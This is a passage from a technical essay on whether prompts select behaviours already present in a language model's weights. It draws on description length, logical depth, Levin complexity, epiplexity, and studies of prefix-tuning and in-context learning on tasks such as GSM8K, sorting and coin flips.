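- *C*(*T* at score *d* | *W*) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can also read the weights *W*.
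- The first minus the second is the information that the model holds about the task at that score.

If a task took ten million bits from scratch and 5,000 with the weights, the model would contain 9,995,000 bits of information about it. Conditional description length, as used so far, applies to one exact behaviour, but this measure also covers partial success. That matters because the last few points on a test can take far more bits than the first few. The superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks take many bits from scratch but few with the weights.

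To estimate the second quantity, Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote many programs and recorded the length and score of each. They used three open models, SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and two versions of Olmo3 (7 and 32 billion). The tasks were school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test, translation from English to French, and following instructions that a computer can check, such as using only lower-case letters.

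Some of the programs stored a prompt to put in front of each question, some stored a small set of extra weights to add to the model, and others stored training examples. A program's length included its script and everything stored with it, and any stored text was compressed with the help of the model. Text that the model predicts well therefore adds very few bits.

Without adaptation, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K. With a 4,358-bit program, Olmo3-32B reached 72.2 percent. For translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score from 22.63 to 34.43. The script for running a model with a stored prompt takes up 3,704 bits by itself. If both programs used this script, as most of the best very short programs did, their compressed prompts took up only about 650 and 290 bits.

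They also compared the same models at different stages of training. For GSM8K the main results were as follows:

| Weights supplied | Program length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B after pre-training | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B after pre-training | about 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B with random weights | any length tried | 1.1% at best |
| Olmo3-7B after pre-training | about 5 million | 67.6%, its best |
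| SmolLM3 after pre-training | about 50 billion | 58.4%, its best |
| SmolLM3 after post-training | little gain beyond about 10,000 | 82.8%, its best |

Pre-training therefore made high scores possible, and post-training reduced the number of bits needed to reach them. The two results for Olmo3-32B also partly settle the debate. The first 72 points took a few thousand bits, which supporters of the hypothesis could cite, while critics could cite the next six points, which took about 275 times as many.

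### How far to trust the figures

All these lengths are upper bounds, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. The figure of 50 billion bits for SmolLM3 is almost certainly far too high. It is about the size of the whole model at 16 bits per weight, which suggests that the program stored a complete set of retrained weights. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues retrained the model on a set of examples that takes up only about 30 million bits. A program that stored those examples and repeated the training should produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long.

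The study gives no value for the first quantity, the length of the shortest program without a model, so it does not show how much information any of the models holds about a task. The 1.1 percent from random weights shows only that training on mathematics problems alone did not work. A program can score 67.6 percent without being given a model by including the pre-trained weights of Olmo3-7B and a short adaptation. Those weights take up about 112 billion bits, or about 89 billion when compressed with an ordinary zip program. The shortest program could be any length below that. A compact solver for school mathematics might be far smaller, and the model would then hold correspondingly less information about the task.

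The count also leaves out the software libraries a program uses, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat as part of the computer. They admit that someone could abuse this rule by hiding the whole solution in a library. They did not do so, and they used mostly standard libraries for running language models. More important for the selection claim, they count only the finished program, not the work of finding it. Some of the programs came from training on hundreds of thousands of examples. Finding a short address may take a lot of searching, as the random subnetworks show.

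The post-training data partly explains why program length dropped after post-training. For both SmolLM3 and Olmo3, it included the training problems for GSM8K and for the instruction-following test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this, and they added two other tasks to help separate this effect from a more general one. Post-training also used a lot of data, about 150 gigabytes for SmolLM3 by their estimate, so some of what the program previously had to supply could have moved into the weights.

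### Short programs that train the model

Even if its length were measured perfectly, a short program would not prove selection, because it can retrain the model before answering. The programs that store training examples use the model to decompress a batch of examples, adjust the model's weights to fit that batch, and repeat until the examples run out. They answer questions only after this, using the new weights. These programs scored best among those of intermediate length.

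A program of this kind may be only a few hundred thousand bits long, so by this measure the original weights hold most of what the task needs. But the model answers the questions using weights that training has changed. The program's length is the same whether training assembled a new mechanism (construction) or strengthened one that was already complete but rarely active (selection, using a few examples instead of a prompt).

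The pre-trained weights matter in both cases, because the same methods got almost nowhere from random weights. The pre-trained weights may already contain the skill, or they may make it easy to learn. Similarly, a person who reads Spanish can learn Italian from a thin textbook because they already know most of the vocabulary and grammar in a slightly different form, but they could not have translated an Italian newspaper accurately before reading the textbook.

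The measure also ignores running time. A program that invented its own practice problems would not have to store any, so it could be very short and still train the model for months.

### Four grades of "already there"

It helps to sort behaviours into four grades instead of asking only whether they were already in the weights. The grades differ in what the weights contain beforehand and what the trigger has to supply.

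A behaviour is ready to run if the weights encode a complete but inactive mechanism for it. The trigger then only has to select that mechanism, as a button selects a song in a jukebox, and 20 bits are enough to pick one out of a million. People usually mean this when they say that a model could do something all along.

A behaviour can also be assembled from stored parts, as Queneau's sonnets are. A model might, for example, put together a French translator only when someone asks for a translation. The trigger has to specify the parts and their arrangement, or give a request from which the model can work them out. The parts are selected, because they were already stored, but the combination is constructed and may be new to the model and even to the world.

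A behaviour is further from being already in the weights if the model has to learn it using a stored procedure. The weights make the learning possible, perhaps with the help of training software, but the specific skill comes from examples or practice. The trigger, or something else outside the model, must supply any information in the examples that the model could not have predicted. A model that learns quickly needs few examples, so the amount of information supplied can still be small.

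The last grade contains behaviours that are merely expressible. Some prompt or mask would produce them, but it would have to be about as long as a description of the behaviour. This grade includes every computable function for the transformer that Qiu and colleagues built, and a trained image classifier for a network of random weights.

The grade depends on the model as well as the behaviour, and further training can change it. After pre-training, SmolLM3 may have been able to assemble or learn a mechanism for solving school mathematics problems, and post-training may have brought that mechanism close to ready to run.

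If a short trigger brings about a behaviour that takes far more bits to describe, and nothing else supplied the missing bits, the behaviour is more than merely expressible and belongs to one of the other three grades. Comparing address and content does not show which of the three. For example, when a few thousand bits take Olmo3-32B to 72.2 percent on GSM8K, they may have switched on a finished solver, or they may have led the model to combine reading, arithmetic and planning in a way it seldom did before. Telling these apart requires looking at what happens between the trigger and the answer.

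## Short descriptions that take long computation to unfold

Comparing address with content by counting bits ignores running time. This is the main gap in any argument from bits alone, because a computer can produce an intricate object from a very short description if it runs for long enough.

The digits of pi are the usual example. The first million decimal digits take up about 3.3 million bits, but a program of a few thousand bits can print them all. An elementary cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1, is a simpler case. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify the whole rule. Under rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour is 1 and the cell itself and its right neighbour are 0, or if the left neighbour is 0 and at least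 one of the other two is 1. Starting from a single 1, the rows go 1, 111, 11001, 1101111, and after a few hundred steps much of the pattern looks random.

"Complex" can therefore mean hard to describe or long to compute, and the counting argument covers only the first.

| Object | Shortest description | Work needed to produce it from that description |
|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Very short | Little more than writing them down |
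| A million coin flips | About a million bits | Little more than copying them |
| The first million digits of pi | Short | A moderate calculation |
| The best move in every chess position | Short (the rules, plus an instruction to search every line of play) | More than any computer could do |

### What extra running time can add

Suppose a closed system starts in state *x*₀ and follows a fixed rule with no element of chance. Anyone who knows the start, the rule and the number of steps can reproduce the state *xₙ* after *n* steps, so

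*K*(*xₙ*) ≤ *K*(*x*₀) + *K*(*n*) + *c*

where *c* covers the rule and the instruction to repeat it. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. A million steps can therefore add about 20 bits to the description length, and a trillion steps about 40. This is a special case of a standard inequality for deterministic transformations, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take as their starting point.

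The same bound applies to a language model running as a closed system. Its random token choices usually come from a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long stream of random-looking numbers. With a ten-token trigger and a 64-bit seed, a million-token text has a conditional description length, given the weights, of at most 254 bits (170 for the trigger, 64 for the seed and 20 for the text's length), plus the code that runs the model. Stored at 17 bits per token, the same text takes 17 million bits.

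Useful things often have short descriptions. "The shortest proof of this theorem" describes a proof in a few words, however long and ingenious the proof is. If one exists, a program can find it by listing every possible text in order of length and checking each, although this could take longer than the age of the universe. A closed system with a verifier can therefore produce a proof that nobody has seen, while the system's description length hardly rises. Finzi and colleagues give similar examples, including AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned only by playing against itself, and mathematicians who reason from axioms.

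The bound applies to the whole state, and a part can be harder to describe than the whole. Borges's library, which contains every possible book, is easier to describe than most of the individual books in it. Extracting a useful part requires either an address that locates it or a test that the system can apply by itself to recognize it.

### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett introduced logical depth in 1988 to measure how much computation an object shows evidence of. He restated the definition in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). An object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps can itself be generated by a program at least *s* bits shorter.

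Bennett treats a program that outputs an object as a possible explanation of how the object came about. A compressible program contains unexplained repetition or pattern, and he counts each redundant bit as an ad hoc assumption. If every program that produces the object quickly needs many such assumptions, the object probably has a long history.

A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them at once. A million coin flips are also shallow, because the quickest program quotes them and can't be compressed. But a program that quotes a million digits of pi can be compressed by almost its whole length, and a program without that redundancy has to calculate the digits. The abstract of Bennett's 1988 paper, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), lists the digits of pi alongside the human body as things with "internal evidence of a nontrivial causal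 history". Pi is a mild case, though, because mathematicians have found very fast ways to calculate it.

Bennett's slow growth law states that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability. This is because a shallow object has a fast program with little redundancy. Appending a short, fast process to that program gives a fast program for the new object, also with little redundancy, so the new object is shallow too.

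Bennett's example is a flask of sterile nutrient. Thermodynamics allows the nutrient to turn into a bacterial culture, but this will not happen in any reasonable time. If someone adds a single bacterium, a culture soon grows. The bacterium hardly changes the energy in the flask, but it brings almost all the depth the culture will ever have.

A bacterium in a flask is the reverse of the jukebox, because the small input holds the design and the large system supplies raw material. But the bacterium is small only compared with the flask. The genome of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, has about 4.6 million letters at two bits each. That is about 9 million bits, as much information as a prompt of more than half a million tokens.

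### The argument with running time included

The slow growth law gives a version of the selection argument that accounts for computation. Let *y* be a long record of a behaviour, such as the answers to a very large set of questions, and suppose that *y* is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance. Suppose also that a model with weights *W*, given a trigger of *n* bits, produces *y* in *t* steps, where *t* is less than *d*.

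Any program that generates the weights in fewer than *d* − *t* steps becomes a program that generates *y* in fewer than *d* steps when we add the trigger and the code that runs the model. By the definition of depth, this longer program is compressible by at least *s* bits. The trigger and the code can account for only about *n* + *c* of these, so the program for the weights must be compressible by at least *s* − *n* − *c* bits. The weights were therefore already (*d* − *t*)-deep, with *s* − *n* − *c* bits of significance.

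Suppose a short definition determines the answers to a million yes/no questions, but any program that answers them all in fewer than 10²⁰ steps has to store nearly the whole table of answers. An 8-billion-weight model performs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token. If it spends ten tokens on each question, it uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations in total, far too few to work out the table from the definition. If the model answers every question correctly after a ten-token trigger, its weights must already hold all but a few thousand of the million bits, either as stored answers or in another form from which it can quickly compute them.

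This rules out one possibility that the counting argument left open in the case of prime numbers, namely that the trigger contained a definition and the model merely followed it. Following the definition would take too long. The weights could still hold a finished mechanism, or parts that the model combines in the time available.

The weak premise is that the behaviour is deep. A behaviour is deep only if no short program produces it quickly, including programs that nobody has thought of yet, and for most behaviours of interest nobody can prove this. For example, modern tests can determine whether a 100-digit number is prime in a fraction of a second. Someone who knew only the method of trying every divisor would think this could take around 10⁵⁰ divisions, and would conclude that a model that answered quickly had memorised the result.

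The premise about running time can fail too. If the trigger makes the model write 100,000 tokens of working before it answers, *t* is 10,000 times larger than for a ten-token answer, and the model may have computed an answer that seemed to be stored in it already.

### Triggers that are expensive to find

The inequality subtracts the trigger's length from the significance. When *s* is much larger than *n* + *c*, the depth must be in the weights. Otherwise, some or all of the depth may be in the trigger, because a short string can hold the result of a very long computation.

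Suppose, for example, that a model's weights include an encrypted file and the decryption algorithm, and the trigger is the cryptographic key. A 128-bit key fits into eight ordinary tokens. With it, the model can decrypt the file almost immediately. If the cipher has no weakness, someone without the key has to try about 2¹²⁷ keys on average. At a billion billion tries per second, that would take about five trillion years.

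An encrypted file contains the message and the key contains none of it, so in terms of bits the key selects something already present. But if only one key turns the file into readable text, the file also determines the key. "The key that makes this file readable" is then a short description of the key given the file, but finding the key from that description takes trillions of years. In Bennett's terms, the key is deep relative to the file, because every near-shortest program that computes the key from the file is slow. Typing in the key therefore adds very few bits to what the file already determines, but saves an enormous amount of computation.

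The key is the same string whether its owner picked it at random before encrypting the file or a stranger found it by search. A prompt doesn't show where it came from either. If an engineer tests a million candidate prompts and keeps the best, the choice contributes at most 20 bits, but the winning prompt reflects the results of a million tests. Anyone who copies it benefits from the search without repeating it. What the prompt brings about may still be mostly in the weights, in which case the search served to locate it. If the search was for something short, such as a factor of a large number, the prompt may contain the whole answer.

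The computer scientist Leonid Levin put program length and running time on a single scale. The Levin complexity of an object *x* is

*Kt*(*x*) = the smallest value of (length of *p* + log₂ of the running time of *p*)

over all programs *p* that produce *x*. One extra bit of program costs the same as a doubling of the running time, which is the rate at which guessing works, since each unknown bit doubles the number of possibilities. Given the encrypted file, quoting the key costs 128 bits, while searching for it costs a short program plus about 127 doublings, so Levin's measure puts the two at nearly the same price. For a million digits of pi, calculating is far cheaper than quoting, since it costs a few thousand bits for the program and perhaps 40 for the time.

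If a trigger produces a behaviour, the behaviour's Levin complexity given the model's weights is at most the length of the trigger in bits, plus log₂ of the running time, plus a constant. The time term stays small in practice. Finzi and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, took about 10²⁵ operations. A running time that long would add 83 bits, or about five tokens. No short trigger can therefore produce a behaviour whose Levin complexity given the weights is a million bits, even if the model runs for as long as is practical.

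### Information that an observer can use

Description length treats the encrypted file and the decrypted message as nearly equivalent once the key is known, and Shannon's information theory, the standard mathematical account of communication, has the same blind spot. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that an opponent's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, even though the people who intercept them may learn nothing. They proposed a measure that depends on who is looking. For a given family *V* of predictors, the usable information that *X* carries about *Y* is

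*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

The first term is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any predictor in the family can reach when guessing *Y* without seeing *X*. The second is the lowest that any predictor in the family can reach when it sees *X*. If the family includes every possible predictor, the measure reduces to ordinary mutual information.

Suppose the plans consist of ten independent yes/no decisions and the encrypted message fully determines them. The mutual information between the message and the plans is ten bits, but the usable information is about zero for predictors that cannot break the cipher. Decrypting the message raises the usable information to ten bits, a point that *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) makes in general terms. This is consistent with the rule that processing cannot create information because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing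 only makes existing information easier to use.

The same distinction applies to weights. If a model's weights hold an encrypted message, an inspector with ordinary tools could search them and find no usable information about it, although the whole message is there.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues object that this measure limits the time a predictor takes to answer but not the time it takes to find a good predictor. They also object that it measures how unpredictable data are, not how much structure there is to learn. Their alternative, epiplexity, uses a description length with a time limit, divided into pattern and noise.

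Epiplexity is defined for an observer with a time budget *T*. Each program that can assign probabilities to the data within that budget is scored by adding its length to the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities. The epiplexity is the length of the program with the lowest score, and the time-bounded entropy is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with that program. Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than one that treats heads and tails as equally likely. A repeating pattern has little entropy and little epiplexity.

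On this definition, computation can create information. Finzi and colleagues consider a secure pseudorandom generator that stretches *k* random bits into *n*. They prove that its output has a time-bounded entropy close to *n* for any observer whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, even though the output can be described in at most about *k* bits. But the extra information is all noise, and the epiplexity barely rises above a constant. They can prove much less about structure. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), then there are data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size. They call this a very modest amount.

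In experiments that go further than their proofs, they trained transformers to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps of a cellular automaton. The models soon learned rule 15, which produces a simple periodic pattern. They made no progress on rule 30 and could not distinguish its output from noise. On rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three rules are eight bits long and ran for the same number of steps, so neither the length of a rule nor the amount of computation determines how much learnable structure the output contains.

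Another experiment with rule 54 is more relevant to what a model's weights have to contain. One version of the model had to give the final row directly, while the other could write out the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct version did better, and its epiplexity rose as the compute budget grew. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step version suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the direct version was learning a growing collection of shortcuts, such as which patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide, and that the step-by-step version had probably learned the rule itself. They infer this from the scores and do not report finding the shortcuts inside the network.

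If this is right, a behaviour with a short description for a slow system needs a long one for a fast system. A model that performs such a behaviour quickly after a short trigger must have the long description in its weights. If the model has time to write out the steps, it may need only the rule, which the trigger could supply.

### How well epiplexity has held up

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training runs. Their simpler method measures the area between the training loss curve and the final loss, since they reason that a long, steady fall in loss means the model is absorbing a lot. They acknowledge that this method isn't rigorous. A stricter method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives values several times smaller, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

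They also claim that data with more epiplexity tend to produce models that do better on unfamiliar tasks. In one test they trained models on the same chess games in two formats, with the final board either after the moves or before them. Working out the moves from the final board is harder, and the board-first format had higher epiplexity. After further training, both kinds of model solved chess puzzles equally well, but the board-first models were clearly better at judging which side had the advantage.

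Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) call the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks "largely untested" in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper. They trained a small model on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average test accuracy (p = 0.05), though five points are very few for a correlation. When they used epiplexity to choose training data for a model with 1.3 billion weights, its average accuracy was 43.3 percent, compared with 42.8 for the best existing method and 42.2 without selection. For a model about a tenth of the size, the lead over the existing method was only 0.1 points, less than the variation between runs.

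A dataset can also contain a lot of structure that is irrelevant to the task. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) compares two artificial datasets, one with an elaborate background pattern and few clues to the task, and the other with a plainer background and many clues. A score meant to reflect total learned structure ranked the first dataset higher in all three runs, but the second gave better accuracy on the task in two of them. Li's score was essentially the lowest loss the model reached. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity differently, and in their chess experiment the format with more epiplexity was also harder to predict. Li's result is therefore evidence against a simpler measure than epiplexity. The general point still holds, and Finzi and colleagues write that epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular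 task.

This dispute is about choosing training data. The selection argument relies only on the definition, under which the length of a description depends on the time available to carry it out.

### From the theorems to a real network

Logical depth cannot be computed in general. Bennett notes that it is possible to prove that an object is deep, with exponential effort, but never that it is shallow. *Feasible Depth* defines more practical versions of depth for very simple machines and for polynomial-time computation, and *On the polynomial depth of various sets of random strings* (2010) defines others. Versions of the slow growth law hold for these definitions, but only for correspondingly weaker processes.

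The meaning of "fast" also differs between versions of the law. *Depth, Highness and DNR degrees* (2015) uses the version for infinite sequences and describes creating depth as taking more than a "recursive amount" of time. Any time limit that a program could calculate in advance therefore counts as fast, even one far longer than the age of the universe, so a model that writes for a minute and one that writes for a year are both fast. The finite version can distinguish them because it has explicit values for *d*, *s* and *t*, but its constants may outweigh those values in a small example.

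Both versions concern exact strings, while real models make mistakes. A table of answers can be deep even though a shallow rule of thumb gets 90 percent of them right, so a model that scores 90 percent after a short trigger may contain none of the depth. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) makes a related point about epiplexity, describing it as a static quantity independent of how learning actually takes place. Ordinary training might never find a program that exists within the time budget.

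The theorems also count steps on a general-purpose machine, where each step can use the result of the one before. A transformer with 8 billion weights does about 16 billion operations per token, but it does most of them in parallel, within a few dozen sequential layers. A calculation that needs a thousand sequential steps may therefore not fit into a single token, even if the total number of operations is sufficient. Counting all 16 billion operations as running time overstates what the network can compute before it answers. If a model answers such a problem correctly in its first token, this is stronger evidence that something was already stored in the weights than the inequality alone would suggest.

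## What a prompt can change inside a trained transformer

Counting bits and steps cannot show whether a trigger switched on a finished mechanism or led the model to assemble one. For a prompt, the answer depends on how a transformer uses the text before a query. The prompt does not change the weights and affects later tokens only through attention.

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Attention usually has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights.

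For the token at position *i*, a head computes a score *s*ᵢⱼ for every position *j* that the token can draw on. The score depends on the vectors at both positions. The head turns the scores into shares that add up to one,

*A*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(*s*ᵢᵣ)

and outputs the weighted average

*t*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

where *v*ⱼ is a vector that the head computes from position *j* alone.

### How a prefix changes attention

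*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) derives how text placed before a query affects an attention head. The paper analyses prefix-tuning, which puts tuned vectors before the text at every layer and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Any hard prompt can be written as a soft prompt, and any soft prompt as a prefix, but not the other way round. The limits of a prefix therefore also apply to a prompt in the same place.

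Suppose the prefix is a single vector, and position *i* gives it a share *a*ᵢ of its attention. The prefix adds one term to the sum under the fraction and leaves the scores of the other tokens as they were. Each of those tokens therefore gets

*A*′ᵢⱼ = (1 − *a*ᵢ) *A*ᵢⱼ

and the head outputs

*t*′ᵢ = *a*ᵢ *v*₀ + (1 − *a*ᵢ) *t*ᵢ

where *v*₀ is the vector that the head computes from the prefix.

If a token gives three words 60, 30 and 10 percent of its attention, adding a prefix that takes half leaves them with 30, 15 and 5 percent. The first word still gets twice as much as the second, and no prefix can change that ratio. The prefix also pulls the output towards *v*₀, which is the same for every query, and the query affects only how strong the pull is. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights further, changes how the head computes its scores, so it can change how the words rank by attention.

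A prefix of ten vectors can shift an attention layer's output in up to ten independent directions. In the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, however, the model divided its attention among the prefix positions in almost the same way for every input, so the direction of the shift hardly changed.

The derivation holds for any head as long as the prefix has not already changed the other vectors entering the layer. In a complete model, only the first attention layer meets this condition. By the second, attention to the prefix has changed the vectors for the query's words, so their scores can change too. The derivation also covers tuned vectors placed after the text, but Petrov and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary prompt can do more when placed after the query than before it.

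### Sorting in the other direction

Petrov and colleagues tested the result on a transformer with one layer and one head. They trained it on random sequences of ten digits, each followed by the same digits in ascending order, until it sorted 91 percent of new sequences without a mistake. When they then tried to make it sort in descending order, full fine-tuning reached 85 percent and a tuned prefix of one vector reached 0 percent. The attention patterns show why the prefix failed. With the prefix in place, the head still attends to the smallest digits first, whereas after full fine-tuning it attends to the largest digits first.

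A second model, with one layer and four attention heads, learned four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding 1 to each digit, and adding 2. The input did not specify the task, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. With a tuned prefix, it did the chosen task correctly in 90 to 98 percent of cases. One head attended to large digits first, one to small digits first, and two to the digits in order. Petrov and colleagues think the attention layer works on all four tasks at once, and the MLP then produces one of the results. Without a prefix, the attention output at the last input position did not indicate which task the model would do, but with a prefix, the outputs formed four separate clusters.

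This is selection in a very pure form. The mechanisms were all in place, and two bits are enough to choose among four tasks.

The third experiment used a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks and tested it on two new ones. The first was to sort in ascending order and add 1 to each digit, so that 2, 6, 2, 1 becomes 2, 3, 3, 7. A prefix of ten vectors raised accuracy from 0 to 93 percent. The second was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs in the sequence, so that 2, 6, 2, 1 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. Accuracy with a prefix was 1 percent on this task. The model had already learned to sort and to add, and the prefix caused it to combine the two, but none of the four training tasks had required it to find matching digits and count them.

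A shortage of adjustable numbers does not fully explain the failure. Petrov and colleagues took a four-layer model with the same training and applied LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a small set of trained corrections to a model's weights. The model learned to count occurrences with 92 percent accuracy, while a prefix with as many adjustable numbers left it at 0 percent.

The first-layer derivation explains the failure to sort in descending order, because that model had only one attention layer. It does not explain the deeper models' failure to count, because a prefix can affect attention in their later layers. Training did not find a prefix that made those models count, but one may still exist.

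### What changes in deeper layers

Petrov and colleagues worked out how a prefix affects a second attention layer in a simplified network without MLPs. The prefix shifts each token's vector before the second layer computes its scores. The new score between positions *i* and *j* is the sum of four terms: a constant, a term that depends on the token at *i*, a term that depends on the token at *j*, and the original score scaled down. The size of each term also depends on how much each position attended to the prefix.

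The term that depends on the token at *j* can reorder attention, for example by making every position attend more to numbers than to words. But the prefix cannot introduce a new way of comparing two tokens. If the second layer has no means of matching a pronoun to the right noun, shifting the vectors in this way will not supply one, although full fine-tuning can. The effects are harder to analyse when there are MLPs and further layers in between, and Petrov and colleagues have no general theorem for them.

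They also say that they mostly studied toy problems and that it remains open how far the limits apply to large models. The abstract of their paper's first version said that prompting and related methods "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns", but the published version says that they "may not be able to".

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, tuned prefixes for two full-sized language models, LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They ignored the attention that went to the prefix and rescaled the rest to add up to one. In the first layer, the rescaled pattern should be the same as without a prefix. They examined the last layer, where the pattern had changed a good deal.

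The theorem doesn't cover the last layer, so this doesn't contradict it. The evidence is also thin, since the attention maps come from two test inputs. A second measurement compared the internal vectors at layer 18 of the Qwen model with and without a prefix. Their similarity, where 1 means no difference, was 0.88 with 16 prefix vectors, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64. With LoRA it was 0.998.

The prefixes changed what happened inside the model far more than LoRA did, but they worked less well. On a test of reasoning about dates, with one training example for each possible answer, LLaMA2 scored 21.3 percent with a prefix and 67.4 percent with LoRA. Wang and colleagues attribute the prefixes' weaker performance to competition for attention between the prefix and the query. A long prefix takes attention away from the query, and a short one has little influence on a long query.

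Petrov and colleagues suggest using prefix-tuning to test what a model can do. If no prefix can be found for a task, they write, the model probably lacks a skill the task requires. This inference is reasonable for a toy model whose training is known, but in a large model a prefix may fail because its effect on the model overwhelmed that of the question.

These limits do not apply to all transformers. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) shows that some transformers can approximate any function in a broad class as closely as desired when only the prefix is changed. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) describes this result as one of several that use transformers with weights designed for the purpose. Like the proof for the universal interpreter that Qiu and colleagues built,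 these proofs show what some transformer can do, but don't establish that a trained one will do the same. The prompts can also be impractically long. Meyer and colleagues calculate that one of these constructions would need a prompt longer than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ to memorise two short pairs of inputs and outputs.

No such result can hold for every transformer. If an MLP multiplied everything that passed through it by zero, no prefix would make any difference.

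### Prompts as evidence about the task

A prompt acts on a transformer through attention. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) ask in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* what an ideally trained network of any architecture would do with a prompt.

Suppose a network learns to predict sequences that come from many different tasks, with no label to say which task produced which sequence. The predictor with the lowest average loss has a separate way of predicting for each task and a weight for how probable each task is. As it reads, it gives more weight to tasks that make the text so far likely, following Bayes' rule:

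P(task | text) ∝ P(text | task) × P(task)

It then uses these weights to average the predictions for all the tasks. A network that is flexible enough and trains for long enough will come close to this predictor.

On this account, a prompt is evidence about the task. Genewein and colleagues show that when the desired behaviour is a single task from the training mix, some long enough hard prompt will bring the ideal predictor arbitrarily close to optimal performance. This result gives a proof of what Reynolds and McDonell call "task location".

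They tested the idea with coins. Each training sequence was a series of flips of one coin, whose chance of heads was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The ideal predictor for such sequences is Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* heads in *n* flips.

The first target was a single coin that comes up heads 20 percent of the time. A hard prompt here is a made-up series of flips. Six flips with one head bring the estimate to 25 percent, and six with no heads bring it to 12.5 percent, so neither prompt gives the right value. The estimate is also unstable, since three heads in a row after the one-head prompt would raise it from 25 to 45 percent. A prompt of 1,000 flips with 200 heads would fix the estimate at almost exactly 20 percent, and three more heads would barely move it. But the training sequences were only 100 flips long, so a real network may not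 handle such a long prompt well.

Genewein and colleagues gave a small transformer and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads one item at a time) six-position prefixes. None of the 64 possible hard prefixes was good enough. A tuned soft prefix of the same length made both networks predict as well as possible on sequences of up to 50 flips, the length used for tuning, and only slightly worse at 200.

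The second target was a mixture of two coins, one landing heads 20 percent of the time and the other 80 percent, with each sequence equally likely to come from either. The ideal strategy is to start by predicting a 50 percent chance of heads and move quickly towards 20 or 80 once the flips show which coin it is. No type of prefix got either network to do this, and neither did longer prefixes of 25 positions. Full fine-tuning did, and so did LoRA on the transformer.

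A hard prompt is a series of flips, and because training covered every possible coin evenly, no series of flips can make both a 20 percent coin and an 80 percent coin probable while making the values between them improbable. Flips that make the 80 percent coin more probable make the 20 percent coin less probable, and equal numbers of heads and tails point to a coin of about 50 percent. Soft prompts are not series of flips, so the theory does not strictly apply to them. They improved the predictions but fell short of the best possible score.

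Both coins were in the training mix, and the trained predictor could handle either one, but the prompt could not produce the right combination. A model can therefore have every component of a behaviour, and the behaviour can be very short to describe, yet no prompt may exist that produces it. In Petrov and colleagues' 40-layer model, by contrast, a prefix did combine two stored skills. Whether a prompt can recombine skills depends on whether the model has some way to join them.

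Genewein and colleagues describe another limit. If a task requires behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the training mix, a prompt will not produce it. They cite experiments by Petrov and colleagues in support. But they add that it is hard to say what would count as new for a large language model, since nobody has a list of its training tasks.

This matters for the selection claim because one of the tasks might be "following written instructions", and a prompt that selects that task can also describe something that no training text contained. In the extreme case, the mix contains every predictor that a computer could run. Genewein and colleagues show that a prompt can bring such a universal predictor arbitrarily close to any computable behaviour. The prompt may have to be very long, and whether a short one would suffice is an open problem. Nearly all the information about the behaviour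 then has to come from the prompt, just as it comes from the program given to a universal interpreter.

### Few positions, many bits

A prompt of six coin flips carries six bits. The transformer in the coin experiments used vectors of 128 numbers, so a soft prompt of the same length consists of 768 numbers. At 16 bits each, it can hold about 12,000 bits, or 2,000 times as much as the coin flips.

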